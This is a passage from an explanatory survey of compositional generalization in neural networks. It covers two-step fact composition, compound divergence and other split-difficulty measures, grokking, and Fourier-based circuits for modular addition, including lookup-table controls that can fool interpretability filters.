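The second row shows that putting isolated facts in the right position is not enough. Practised facts must also appear in the new format, presumably because those facts connect the format to the two-step questions. Venuto and Venuto hypothesise this connection, and the table is consistent with it, but they did not trace how the network used the new examples.

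The experiment shows that a standard transformer can combine facts it never combined in training, so the earlier scores of zero reflect the training data as well as the design of the network. The result is less certain for larger graphs. On the original graph of 2,000 entities, accuracy on isolated facts improved but did not reach 100 percent in the training time available, and showing only some isolated facts in the new format didn't help.

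### Facts in ordinary language

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar gap with facts written as sentences. They trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, the training text also included two-step statements, such as when a person's friend was born. The other group appeared only in ordinary biographies, and all their friends and enemies were also in that group.

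In the best version of the experiment, the GPT-2 model correctly answered 76 percent of two-step questions about people in the first group who did not appear in the later question-and-answer training. For the second group, it correctly answered only 1 percent of two-step questions but 82 percent of single-fact questions, so it had many of the facts it needed.

Unlike the split by Wang and colleagues, this one separates people as well as facts. Nobody in the second group appears in a two-step statement, so the failure could come from the people or from the facts. The 76 percent may also overstate the model's ability to combine facts, since the extra statements give two-step answers for people in the first group. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations with particular people rather than a reusable rule.

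Large pretrained models do better on two-step questions about facts they already know. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which correctly answered 51 to 54 percent of a set of two-step questions from their own knowledge. Shi then fine-tuned the models on altered facts, for example that a certain person is now a citizen of Japan. The models could repeat the new facts almost every time, but they answered only about 30 percent of questions correctly when a new fact was the first step, as in "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?"

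When the new fact was the last step, the models got 81 to 89 percent right. This seems to contradict the studies in which the second step was harder, but it is poor evidence that the models combined two facts. The answer to these questions is "Japan", the word that fine-tuning had just trained the models to produce. Fine-tuning also made the models worse at similar facts about other people. One model kept only 42 percent of the answers it had previously got right, so it may have been giving the new answer too often.

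Shi raised accuracy from 30 percent to between 62 and 71 percent without training on any two-step questions. This was higher than the models' accuracy on two-step questions about their original knowledge. The added training made a model's internal state after a phrase like "her country of citizenship" resemble its state after reading the word "Japan". The models already had the second fact and could use it, but ordinary fine-tuning had not produced an internal state after the first step that the second step could use.

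### Routes through a stored graph

So far, networks have mostly failed to combine facts they saw only separately in training. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. Their graph has a central node with up to 10,000 arms. They trained a transformer on every link in both directions, and on the full routes from the centre to the ends of 75 percent of the arms. They then tested it on the remaining arms by giving it the end of an arm and asking for the route there from the centre.

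The network had seen each link in a test route only in isolation, yet it got up to 100 percent of the routes right. It could even learn to name just the first node on the route, which seems to require tracing the whole route back from its end. When Xu and colleagues put a similar graph in the prompt, a fine-tuned GPT-4o could manage only five steps.

The network probably finds the first node without tracing the arm. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that it gives similar vectors to nodes on the same arm, even when it trains only on single links. It can therefore pick the neighbour of the centre whose vector is most like that of the end node, which takes one comparison however long the arm is. The random graph in Wang and colleagues' experiments offers no such shortcut, because an entity's 20 facts lead to unrelated entities and the question specifies which fact to follow.

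Noroozizadeh and colleagues also made the task harder by letting each arm branch in two at every node, so that it becomes a tree. They then compared two ways of dividing the routes:

- **Split at the leaf.** The experimenter holds out some end nodes, or leaves. A test route can share all but its last node with a training route.
- **Split at the first token.** The experimenter holds out whole trees, so a test route shares only the central node with any training route.

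With both splits, the network trained on every individual link and did better than chance, but the split at the first token was much harder. In a hypothetical case where each tree has eight leaves and a random 75 percent of all leaves are in training, the chance that none of a test leaf's seven neighbours is in training is $0.25^7$, or about 1 in 16,000, so the network has almost always trained on a route into the right tree. With the split at the leaf, a good score may mostly reflect finding a familiar route and changing its end.

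The shape of the graph can affect accuracy even when the split stays the same. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) trained transformers on pairs of nodes from a single graph, each labelled with whether a path leads from one node to the other, and tested them on held-out pairs of nodes that had all appeared in training. The networks were almost perfect on a two-dimensional grid of 100 nodes, but got about 80 percent right on 100 nodes arranged in ten separate chains, where larger networks did no better.

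On a grid whose links all point right or up, a network can solve the task by learning coordinates. If $\Psi(u)$ is the list of coordinates of node $u$, a path leads from $u$ to $v$ exactly when

$$\Psi(v)_i\geq\Psi(u)_i\quad\text{for every coordinate }i$$

With separate chains, the network also has to learn which chain each node belongs to, and short chains give it little evidence. Each node is connected to only four others in a chain of five, but to 19 others in a chain of 20. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60 percent when there were 50 nodes in total and close to 100 percent when there were 200 or more. The lower scores are worse than they look, because most test pairs were unconnected and a network that always answered "no" would have got well over half of them right.

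### What a claim about composition should specify

"The model learned to compose facts" is too vague to predict how a model will do on a new question. Researchers should also report whether each fact had already been combined with others in training, and if so, whether it was used in the first or second step. They should include how long the model trained and whether it could write down the bridge entity, since doing so turns the second step into an ordinary question about a single fact.

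The main experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the claim that, after about 700,000 training steps, the network could answer new two-step questions if it had practised both facts in other combinations. The experiment on the graph with separate arms supports the claim that the network could find routes made of links it had trained on only individually, in a graph where nodes on the same route have similar vectors. Neither claim implies the other, and neither covers facts the model learns later.

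## Measuring how far test data lie from training data

Two splits can have the same name and differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers use template splits, for example, to evaluate systems that turn questions into database queries. They replace the names in each query with blanks, so that a query about Ohio and one about Texas become the same template, and then keep all questions with the same template on one side of the split. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, the pretrained model T5 scored 92.5 percent on a random split of GeoQuery, a set of geography questions, and 91.0 percent on a template split. On Spider, which covers many databases, its score fell from 68.0 percent on a random split to 39.6 percent on a template split.

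A split's name identifies the unit the experimenter kept whole, but not how much of the test is still familiar from training. A simple check is to compute the distance from each test example to the nearest training example. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) does this for networks that write programs, and finds distances near zero for its interpolation test and much larger ones for its extrapolation test. A sensible distance is harder to find for sentences. "Jump twice" is one word away from "walk twice", yet SCAN networks that had trained on "jump" only by itself usually got "jump twice" wrong.

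### Compound divergence

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers et al., 2020) proposes a measure that compares the whole training set with the whole test set. The measure requires data generated by known rules. An atom is a single rule, such as the one that introduces the verb "direct", and a compound is a group of rules applied together. For example, the training questions might be "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" Both sets combine the same atoms into different compounds.

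The measure uses one formula for atoms and compounds:

$$\mathcal{D}=1-\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of item $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ is its share in the test set. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no items in common. Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms, which treats the two sets alike. They set it to 0.1 for compounds, because they thought whether a compound occurred in training mattered more than how often.

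An invented case with three compounds shows the effect of this choice. We compare the same test set with two possible training sets.

| Compound | Share of training set 1 | Share of training set 2 | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

With the first training set, the compound divergence is

$$1-(0.8^{0.1}\,0.1^{0.9}+0.1^{0.1}\,0.1^{0.9}+0.1^{0.1}\,0.8^{0.9})=1-(0.123+0.100+0.650)\approx 0.13$$

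With the second, compound C contributes nothing to the sum because it never occurs in training:

$$1-(0.5^{0.1}\,0.1^{0.9}+0.5^{0.1}\,0.1^{0.9}+0)=1-(0.117+0.117)\approx 0.77$$

So the divergence is low when C is rare in training and high when it is absent. With $\alpha=0.5$, the two results would be 0.33 and 0.55, which are much closer together. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the divergence approaches the share of the test set's compounds that are missing from the training set, which is 0 for the first training set and 0.8 for the second.

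Keysers and colleagues also give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one, to avoid counting it twice. They then build a split by adding examples one at a time to the training or test set, aiming for whatever compound divergence they choose while keeping the atom divergence at 0.02 or less.

### Accuracy at different divergences

The team applied the measure to SCAN and to a new dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). CFQ has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them, and a model must translate each one into a database query. Generating CFQ takes 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. The table gives the compound divergence of several kinds of split.

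| Split | CFQ | SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Template of the answer | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Length of the answer | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Built for maximum divergence (three splits) | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.73 to 0.74 |

A template split of CFQ hardly differs from a random split by this measure, because holding out whole templates still leaves nearly all the smaller compounds in the training data.

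An LSTM and two kinds of transformer scored 97 to 99 percent on random splits of CFQ, but only 15 to 19 percent on the splits with maximum divergence. On SCAN, their accuracy fell from almost 100 percent to between 1 and 6 percent. Accuracy fell steadily as divergence increased between these extremes, though on SCAN it stayed close to 100 percent up to a divergence of about 0.2.

One question that every network got wrong was "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The training set had 1,432 questions with two joined verbs and 909 with two joined names, but none with both. The wrong answer that Keysers and colleagues analyse included directing both films but editing only one.

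The existing SCAN splits showed the same pattern, and accuracy fell even faster as divergence rose. The "jump" split has a higher compound divergence than the easier "turn left" split. It also has a slightly higher atom divergence (0.08 against 0.07) and leaves less of the data for training (63 percent against 94 percent), so compound divergence may not be the only reason it is harder.

Length splits are an exception. On CFQ, the networks did worse on the split by answer length than its compound divergence of 0.18 would predict. On SCAN's length split, both transformers scored zero and the LSTM scored about 14 percent. Across CFQ splits, compound divergence still accounted for 81 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for 11 to 22 percent. But the team built most of these splits to vary in divergence, which probably reduced the share of variation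 that length could explain.

Splits with nearly the same divergence can differ in difficulty. The three SCAN splits with maximum divergence have values of 0.736, 0.734 and 0.735, but in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, T5 scored 25, 34 and 11 percent on them. Many different sets of compounds can produce the same divergence, and the test is harder when some compounds are missing from training than when others are.

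Divergences from different datasets are also hard to compare. In *On Using Distribution-Based Compositionality Assessment to Evaluate Compositional Generalisation in Machine Translation*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2023) applied the measure to speeches from the European Parliament. Their atoms were words and grammatical relations, and a compound was a pair of words in a particular relation. Even random splits had a compound divergence between 0.52 and 0.60, and smaller test sets gave higher values. Real language has so many rare word pairs that any new sample contains many of them.

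Raising the divergence from 0.1 to 1 lowered translation scores by only 4 to 8 percent. The fall is much smaller than on CFQ partly because a translation with one bad phrase still gets most of the credit. The divergence calculation also left out the most common and the rarest words, so many word pairs in the test were still familiar from training.

### Missing pairs of symbols

Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, tried to predict which individual examples a model would get wrong. They fine-tuned four models, two sizes each of T5 and BART, to translate questions into short programs. The models tended to fail on the same examples. Depending on the dataset, all four were right or all four were wrong on 75 to 87 percent of examples, compared with the 16 to 57 percent expected if their errors were independent. Whether an example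 was hard therefore depended mostly on the example and the training data, at least for these fairly similar models.

They proposed that an example is hard if its program contains a small group of connected symbols that never occurred together in training. For instance, one sentence asserts that dogs outnumber white animals or that there is a dog, and its program needs `exists` directly inside `or`. That pair was missing from training, and all four models wrote the long first part correctly but made a mistake where `exists` should have come.

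A missing pair matters less if training contains a similar one. Bogin and colleagues call two symbols similar if they occur next to the same other symbols. If `exists` and `most` always occur inside the same symbols, but share only one of the two symbols that occur inside them, their similarity is the average of 100 and 50 percent, or 75 percent. The predicted ease of a test program is then

$$\hat{e}=\min_{s\in S_{\text{test}}}\ \max_{s'\in S_{\text{train}}}\ \text{sim}(s,s')$$

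where $S_{\text{test}}$ contains the small structures in that program and $S_{\text{train}}$ those in the training set. In other words, the rule finds the closest training match for each structure, and the worst of these matches sets the prediction.

With the best structure size for each dataset, the rule distinguished solved examples from unsolved ones with AUROC scores between .78 and .93. Program length did no better than guessing, though these splits did not deliberately hold out long programs. The rule also predicted the average difficulty of whole splits better than a variant of compound divergence. On 124 splits of COVR, an artificial dataset, its predictions correlated with accuracy at .79 when it used pairs of symbols, compared with .36 for the divergence.

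Bogin and colleagues then used the rule to build harder splits. The table gives average accuracy in percent on COVR and on Overnight, another dataset of questions and programs.

| What the split withholds | COVR | Overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen templates | 94.6 | 54.2 |
| A whole group of similar pairs, one symbol inside another | 19.7 | 8.4 |
| Half of such a group | 92.6 | 38.6 |

This helps explain why results on template splits vary so much. A random choice of templates may leave every important pair, or a similar one, in the training data. Results on the harder splits also varied widely, so withholding a group of pairs doesn't guarantee that a model will fail.

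### When more variety raises the divergence

Similarity also helps explain how a split can become easier as its compound divergence rises. In SCAN, networks learned to use "jump" in new combinations once training included many other verbs. Suppose commands with new verbs are added until they make up 95 percent of the training set, and none of their compounds occur in the test set. Every compound the two sets share is then a twentieth as common in training as before, which divides the sum in the formula by $20^{0.1}\approx1.35$. A divergence of 0.50 rises to 0.63, even though the extra verbs give the network more evidence for the rule.

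Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, argue that type diversity matters more than compound divergence. Type diversity is the number of different ways the training data build a phrase of a given type. For example, "a cat" and "a cat on a mat" are two ways to build a noun phrase. The researchers generated over a hundred versions of SCAN and found that models trained on more type-diverse data were more accurate on both new words and new structures. They note that this result contradicts the claim that compound divergence explains difficulty.

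Moisio and colleagues also re-examined the COGS experiment in which Wu and colleagues added phrases like "a leaf painting the spaceship" to training. Wu and colleagues had credited the resulting improvement on subjects like "the cake on the table" to word order and numbering. When Moisio and colleagues put the new phrases in both subject and object position, accuracy rose from 0 to 32 percent, with large differences between runs. When they put the phrases only in subject position, where order and numbering should help just as much, accuracy was 0.2 percent. The network apparently benefited from evidence that different noun phrases can occur in the same places.

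### Whether splits agree on which model is better

If all compositional splits measured the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* tested this with six modelling approaches: T5, BART, a transformer and two LSTMs without pretraining, and a network designed for compositional tasks. The researchers scored them on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, made with eight splitting strategies.

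Agreement between two splits was measured as the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. The average over all 153 pairs of splits was 0.22, which means that two splits agreed on about 61 percent of model pairs on average, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the same models were retrained with other random seeds and tested on the same split, agreement between the rankings averaged 0.76, or about 88 percent of model pairs.

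Only ten pairs of splits reached 0.7, and five of those included one random split. Using the same splitting strategy did not raise the values much. Splits of different datasets by the same strategy averaged 0.32, slightly less than the 0.38 average for splits of one dataset by different strategies. In a separate comparison, length splits from all four datasets averaged 0.16.

T5 scored 83 percent and BART 79 percent on the COGS generalization set, but on SCAN's "jump" split T5 scored 95 percent and BART 0.4 percent. From the COGS scores alone, one would have expected the two models to do about equally well on "jump".

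A ranking of six approaches is coarse, and when several models score close to zero, as they often do on SCAN, their order is mostly noise. However, the researchers found no relation between how difficult two splits are and how well they agree, so low scores are unlikely to fully explain the disagreement. The results don't rule out a general compositional ability, since each test also requires other skills, such as writing answers in an unfamiliar format. But they mean that "model A is more compositional than model B" is too broad a conclusion to draw from one split, or even from several splits of one dataset.

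### Growing distance from each training example

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, start from single training examples and write test problems at increasing distances from each one. Their examples are 64 problems from programming contests, where a solution counts as correct if it passes every test case. They compared three ways for a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model to learn from these problems:

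- **Imitation:** training on reference solutions.
- **Reinforcement learning:** rewarding the model when its own solutions pass the tests.
- **Worked example:** leaving the model's weights alone and putting the related training problem and its solution in the prompt.

A method that memorises more of the training problems may also do better on their variants, so the researchers compared the two training methods at points where the model solved about 60 percent of the original problems. The table gives the percentage of solutions that were correct.

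| Test problem | Before learning | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, solved in Python | 26 | 61 | 60 | 65 |
| The original, solved in C++ | 24 | 41 | 54 | 57 |
| The same task with a new story | 29 | 31 | 38 | 63 |
| Another problem of the same type | 24 | 19 | 33 | 17 |
| An unrelated problem | 22 | 22 | 35 | 10 |

The three methods look similar on the original problems, but their ranking on problems further from the training data depends on the distance. The worked example is best for the same task with a new story and worst for other problems. Imitation raised the score by 35 points on the original problems but by only 2 when the story changed, so most of the gain depended on the original wording. The errors support this, since after imitation the model chose the wrong type of algorithm less often on the original problems, but almost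 as often as before when the story was new.

The contest sites rate the problems in the last two rows as harder, so comparing each row with the score before learning is safer than comparing scores down a column. Reinforcement learning's lead in those rows is less certain than its lead in C++. When Zhang and colleagues used 256 training problems, or a different model with 8 billion parameters, the methods did about equally well at the two greatest distances.

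### What a curve can show about a procedure

Different explanations of a model's success predict different curves of accuracy against distance from the training data. A model that uses a lookup table of pairs should stay accurate until the test needs a missing pair, and then accuracy should drop suddenly. A model that guesses from similar cases should get worse gradually. If the model has learned a procedure that works for every input, accuracy should not depend on distance, except through side effects such as longer answers. SCAN's rules apply to every command however much the split diverges, so the steady fall in accuracy is good evidence that the networks had not learned those rules in a general form. A single failed test would be weaker evidence, because that test might be hard for some other reason.

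As divergence rises, however, more test questions contain a missing compound. A model that failed all of those questions and solved the rest would have a smoothly falling average, so a smooth curve for a whole test set doesn't show that the model's ability fades gradually. To distinguish the two cases, experimenters need to predict success on single examples, as Bogin and colleagues did.

A flat curve is evidence for a procedure only if the rival explanations predict a fall. A distance scale is more useful if each step rules out a particular kind of lookup table. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses such a scale, based on how many attributes of a test item occurred together in training. For example, suppose objects vary in shape, colour and size. If training includes large squares, large red objects and red squares, but no large red squares,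 a model can still succeed by storing pairs of attributes. A test can rule this out by using items whose attribute pairs are also absent from training.

Distance measures also miss cases where two different combinations of functions give the same result. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained networks to apply sequences of functions to short strings of letters. One function sorts the letters, and another finds the most frequent letter. Applying them in either order gives the same result, so a network trained on one order can answer for the other without carrying out the steps. A measure that compares sequences of functions would still count the second order as new.

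Networks trained only on final answers got almost nothing right on sequences of six functions when no test sequence had an overall effect similar to that of a training sequence. When every test sequence had the same effect as a training sequence, at least for some inputs, the networks scored 70 to 80 percent. In another experiment, each function replaced letters according to its own random code, so no two sequences had the same effect. The networks scored zero on new sequences, even those with only two functions. Networks also trained on the intermediate results were nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length, but did worse when functions appeared in different positions in the test than in training.

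Pruthi and colleagues therefore suggest calling a combination new only if its overall effect is new. They found a similar pattern when Llama 3 8B predicted the output of real programs. Fine-tuning helped much more when the training data included other programs that did the same job as the test programs, even when random strings replaced the function names. However, the programs also differed in other ways that the researchers could not control.

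Compound divergence is also harder to measure for pretrained models, because calculating it requires the training data, which outsiders rarely have in full. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) looks for a measure that needs no split, based on rules that the model itself generates. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed the problem by choosing recent contest questions and subtracting the model's score before learning. This gives a distance from the 64 new examples but not from the rest of the model's training.

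## Small input spaces: modular addition, exhaustive tests and inspection of the model

In arithmetic on a small set of numbers, an experimenter can list every possible input, including those left out of training. The standard example is addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 113² = 12,769 ordered pairs. In a common version of the experiment, a network trains on a random 30 percent of them (3,830 pairs), and the experimenter tests it on the other 8,939.

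Each number appears first in about 34 training pairs and second in about 34, so the random split is also a mild compositional split, like SCAN's random split of commands.

A lookup table of training pairs has no entry for a held-out pair, so it would have to guess and would get about 0.9 percent right. A table that also used the fact that 20 + 50 and 50 + 20 have the same answer would score about 30 percent, because about 30 percent of the held-out pairs appear in training in reverse order. A held-out score close to 100 percent therefore rules out both tables.

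### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind. Each number was a separate symbol without digits, so the network had to learn from the training equations that 57 comes after 56. For such a network, addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are the same task, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other.

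A transformer trained on half the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance for about 100,000 steps, then rose to almost 100 percent by about a million. This was the first report of grokking, the late improvement also seen with two-step questions. An experimenter who stopped after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

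The time a network needs to generalise also depends on how much of the table it trains on. For one operation, which combines rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of training data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 percent when networks trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table. A low score on a small table may therefore mean only that training was too short.

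Grokking doesn't happen with every table. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the networks memorised the training equations but didn't generalise in the time allowed, even when trained on 95 percent of the table. A high score on held-out additions is therefore informative, since a network can memorise most of a table of similar size and still fail on the few entries left out.

### The Fourier procedure

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They call its method Fourier multiplication, and it resembles adding hours on a clock face:

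1. The network turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_ka$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It does this for several values of $k$, called frequencies.
2. It adds the angles for $a$ and $b$ with identities such as
$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$
3. For each possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, adds the results for all its frequencies, and chooses the answer with the highest total.

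The cosine in the last step is 1 for the right answer at every frequency. If the network used only the frequency $k=1$, the next number up would score 0.998, nearly the same as the right answer. The network instead used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it each score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the network's weights, and a weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 percent of the variation in its outputs. Removing any of the five from the outputs made the network perform much worse, and removing all the other frequencies made it perform better. These results are far more detailed evidence of a procedure than a test score is.

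They also proposed a timeline for grokking. The network memorised for the first 1,400 passes through the training data, then built the Fourier procedure while its test score stayed flat. The test score rose sharply only after weight decay had removed what was left of the memorised answers.

Periodic patterns in a model's weights do not by themselves show that it generalises. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, describe a small network trained without weight decay that began to generalise and then switched to memorising, even though it represented the numbers periodically.

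### Different procedures with the same score

Step 2 requires the network to multiply values computed from $a$ by values computed from $b$. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that seemed to avoid this multiplication, and called the method with multiplication the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

A Pizza network places both numbers on a circle and takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding the line. This is hard when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. The two methods therefore give different scores to a possible answer $c$:

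$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos(w_k(a+b-c))\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is close to zero for numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a circle. Networks can compensate by using several frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

Zhong and colleagues studied addition modulo 59. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the outputs for a single circle, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. When they kept only three circles, this network got 91.4 percent of all pairs right, while one with ordinary attention got 100 percent. Both intact networks solve the task, so a normal accuracy test would not have shown the difference.

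Later work questions whether the Clock and the Pizza are two separate procedures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They found that the Clock network's first layer after attention had the same disc-shaped representation as the Pizza network's, and that its activity also depended on the difference between the two numbers. They conclude that the pure Clock is possible but doesn't arise naturally.

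*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general procedure that covers both. It resembles finding a number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Each remainder narrows down the answer, and only one number fits both. In the networks, each frequency picks out a group of likely answers, and the right answer is in every group.

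This dispute is partly about how closely two methods must match to count as the same procedure. Held-out scores can't settle that, because all these networks get nearly every pair right. Inspection may not settle it either. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. In small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour exactly, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal states perfectly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports similar alternatives in pretrained language models, more often when the model's answer was uncertain.

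Networks that use the same procedure can also differ in ways that a test score doesn't show. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and changed how strongly training adjusted each neuron. The Fourier procedure stayed the same, but the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer rose from 154 to 254 out of 256. Test accuracy was 99.8 percent for the smaller circuit and 97.6 percent for the larger one. The larger circuit was more robust to random deletion of neurons, while the smaller one learned subtraction about twice as fast.

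### Fewer inputs, weaker held-out evidence

A smaller table leaves fewer examples for testing. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that fine-tunes language models on 57 of the 81 additions from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 and holds out the other 24. Even if a model gets all 24 right, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 86 to 100 percent. Those 24 are all the additions left out of training, so the interval is useful only for estimating how the same training would do with other additions held out.

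Mirror images also leak more answers when a larger share of the table is in training. With 57 of the 81 additions in training, we expect about 63 percent of the held-out ones to have their mirror image there. A model that ignored the order of the numbers could copy those answers.

The toolkit avoids this with an invented rule that depends on the order of the numbers. If the first number is at least as large as the second, the answer is the sum plus 18; otherwise it is the sum plus 9. So 5 + 3 gives 26 but 3 + 5 gives 17, and copying the answer from the mirrored addition gives the wrong result. A control model trains on the same answers shuffled among the additions, which shows how many held-out answers a model gets right by luck or memory alone.

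Length splits are impossible when a task's inputs are all the pairs from a fixed set of numbers. Addition modulo 113 uses only the numbers 0 to 112, and changing the modulus changes the task. Adding three numbers would make the input longer, but a network built for two numbers can't accept a third.

Holding out a number entirely isn't a fair test either. If the experimenter removes all 225 pairs that contain 57, its symbol stays untrained, like Ann's name in the strict split of the office, and the network has no information about where 57 belongs on the circle. A fairer test would keep one equation, such as 57 + 1 = 58, in the training set and hold out the other 224 pairs. That equation is enough in principle to identify 57, but a network may need many more, as the SCAN networks did with "jump".

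A large input space can have the same problem if it is built from only a few distinct parts. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained image generators on grids of 36 black or white cells. They divided each grid into groups, and each group had to contain an even number of cells of one colour. With six groups of six cells, there are about a billion valid images, so nearly every valid image a generator produces is new. But a group has only 32 valid patterns, and the 4,096 training images contain 24,576 groups, so all 32 patterns almost certainly appear in the training data.

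A generator could therefore produce new valid images from a list of 32 patterns without learning anything about even numbers. Wang and colleagues found that new valid images mostly recombined groups from training. This was almost inevitable for small groups, because training already included nearly every valid one. With groups of 18 cells, most valid patterns were absent from training, but the generators did little better than chance on patterns they hadn't memorised.

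### A lookup table that passes an internal test

Some methods of inspection give perfect results even for a model that has only memorised. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi demonstrated this with addition modulo 113 in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (August 2026). Their control was a pure lookup table that scores the right answer 1 for each of the 3,830 training pairs and scores every answer 0 for all other pairs. On five random splits, it got between 0.76 and 0.91 percent of the held-out pairs right, which is about chance.

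They then applied a filter that researchers use to isolate the Fourier procedure. It keeps only those waves in the outputs that depend on the sum $a+b$. If $h(a,b)$ is the list of scores for a pair, this is the same as averaging over all pairs with the same sum:

$$(Ph)(a,b)=\frac{1}{113}\sum_{t=0}^{112}h(a+t,\,b-t)$$

The additions and subtractions inside $h$ are modulo 113. The held-out pair 40 + 50 is one of 113 pairs that add up to 90. About 34 of these pairs are in the training set, and the table gives the answer 90 a score of 1 for each of them. The other pairs contribute only zeros, so after averaging, 90 has a score of about 0.3 and every other answer has 0. The filtered table therefore gets 40 + 50 right, and it gets every other held-out pair right for the same reason. Accuracy rises from about 0.9 percent to 100 percent.

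The lookup table contains no rule relating one pair to another. The filter supplies one by grouping the pairs by their sums, which is the problem the network was supposed to solve. The table below compares the lookup table with trained networks that had solved the task. Its figures are percentages of all 12,769 pairs.

| Output used | Lookup table | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31 | 95 or more |
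| Only the waves that depend on the sum | 100 | 100 |
| Those waves removed | 30 | 1.3 to 1.5 |

So a perfect filtered score isn't evidence that the model has learned a procedure. Keeping fewer frequencies doesn't solve the problem. Janati and colleagues made a second lookup table that gives more weight to answers with fewer training examples, and it scored 100 percent with only one frequency.

The control most affects one measure of progress that Nanda and colleagues used, the network's error when they kept only the sum-dependent waves at the five main frequencies. This error began to fall before the test score improved, which they took as a sign that the procedure was already forming. Janati and colleagues found a similar early stage in one of their networks, where filtered accuracy was 95 percent while accuracy on held-out pairs was 0.3 percent. A lookup table can also score well after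 filtering, so high filtered accuracy at this stage doesn't show that the network had begun to learn a procedure.

Nanda and colleagues also used a measure that gives better evidence. They removed the five main frequencies and measured the error on training pairs, which rose during the same period. The lookup table still gets every training pair right after the sum-dependent waves are removed, so the network must have been relying less on stored answers of that kind. The control also doesn't cast doubt on the finished network, which gets held-out pairs right without a filter.

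Janati and colleagues trained a new output layer to read answers from a network's internal activity, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the held-out pairs. It got at least 99.4 percent right for healthy networks that had generalised, but at most 1.1 percent for networks that had only memorised. This check doesn't supply the rule, because it never groups held-out pairs by their answers, so the information must come from the network.

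### Exhaustive tests

Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 input pairs, so a computer can easily test a network on all of them. If the network gets every pair right, that result has no sampling error and holds regardless of how the network finds its answers.

A perfect score on all 12,769 pairs doesn't show that a procedure produced the answers, because a lookup table would score as well as a Clock or Pizza network. The training record can help rule out storage. A network trained on all the pairs could have stored every answer, but one trained on only 3,830 can't have stored the other 8,939 answers from training.

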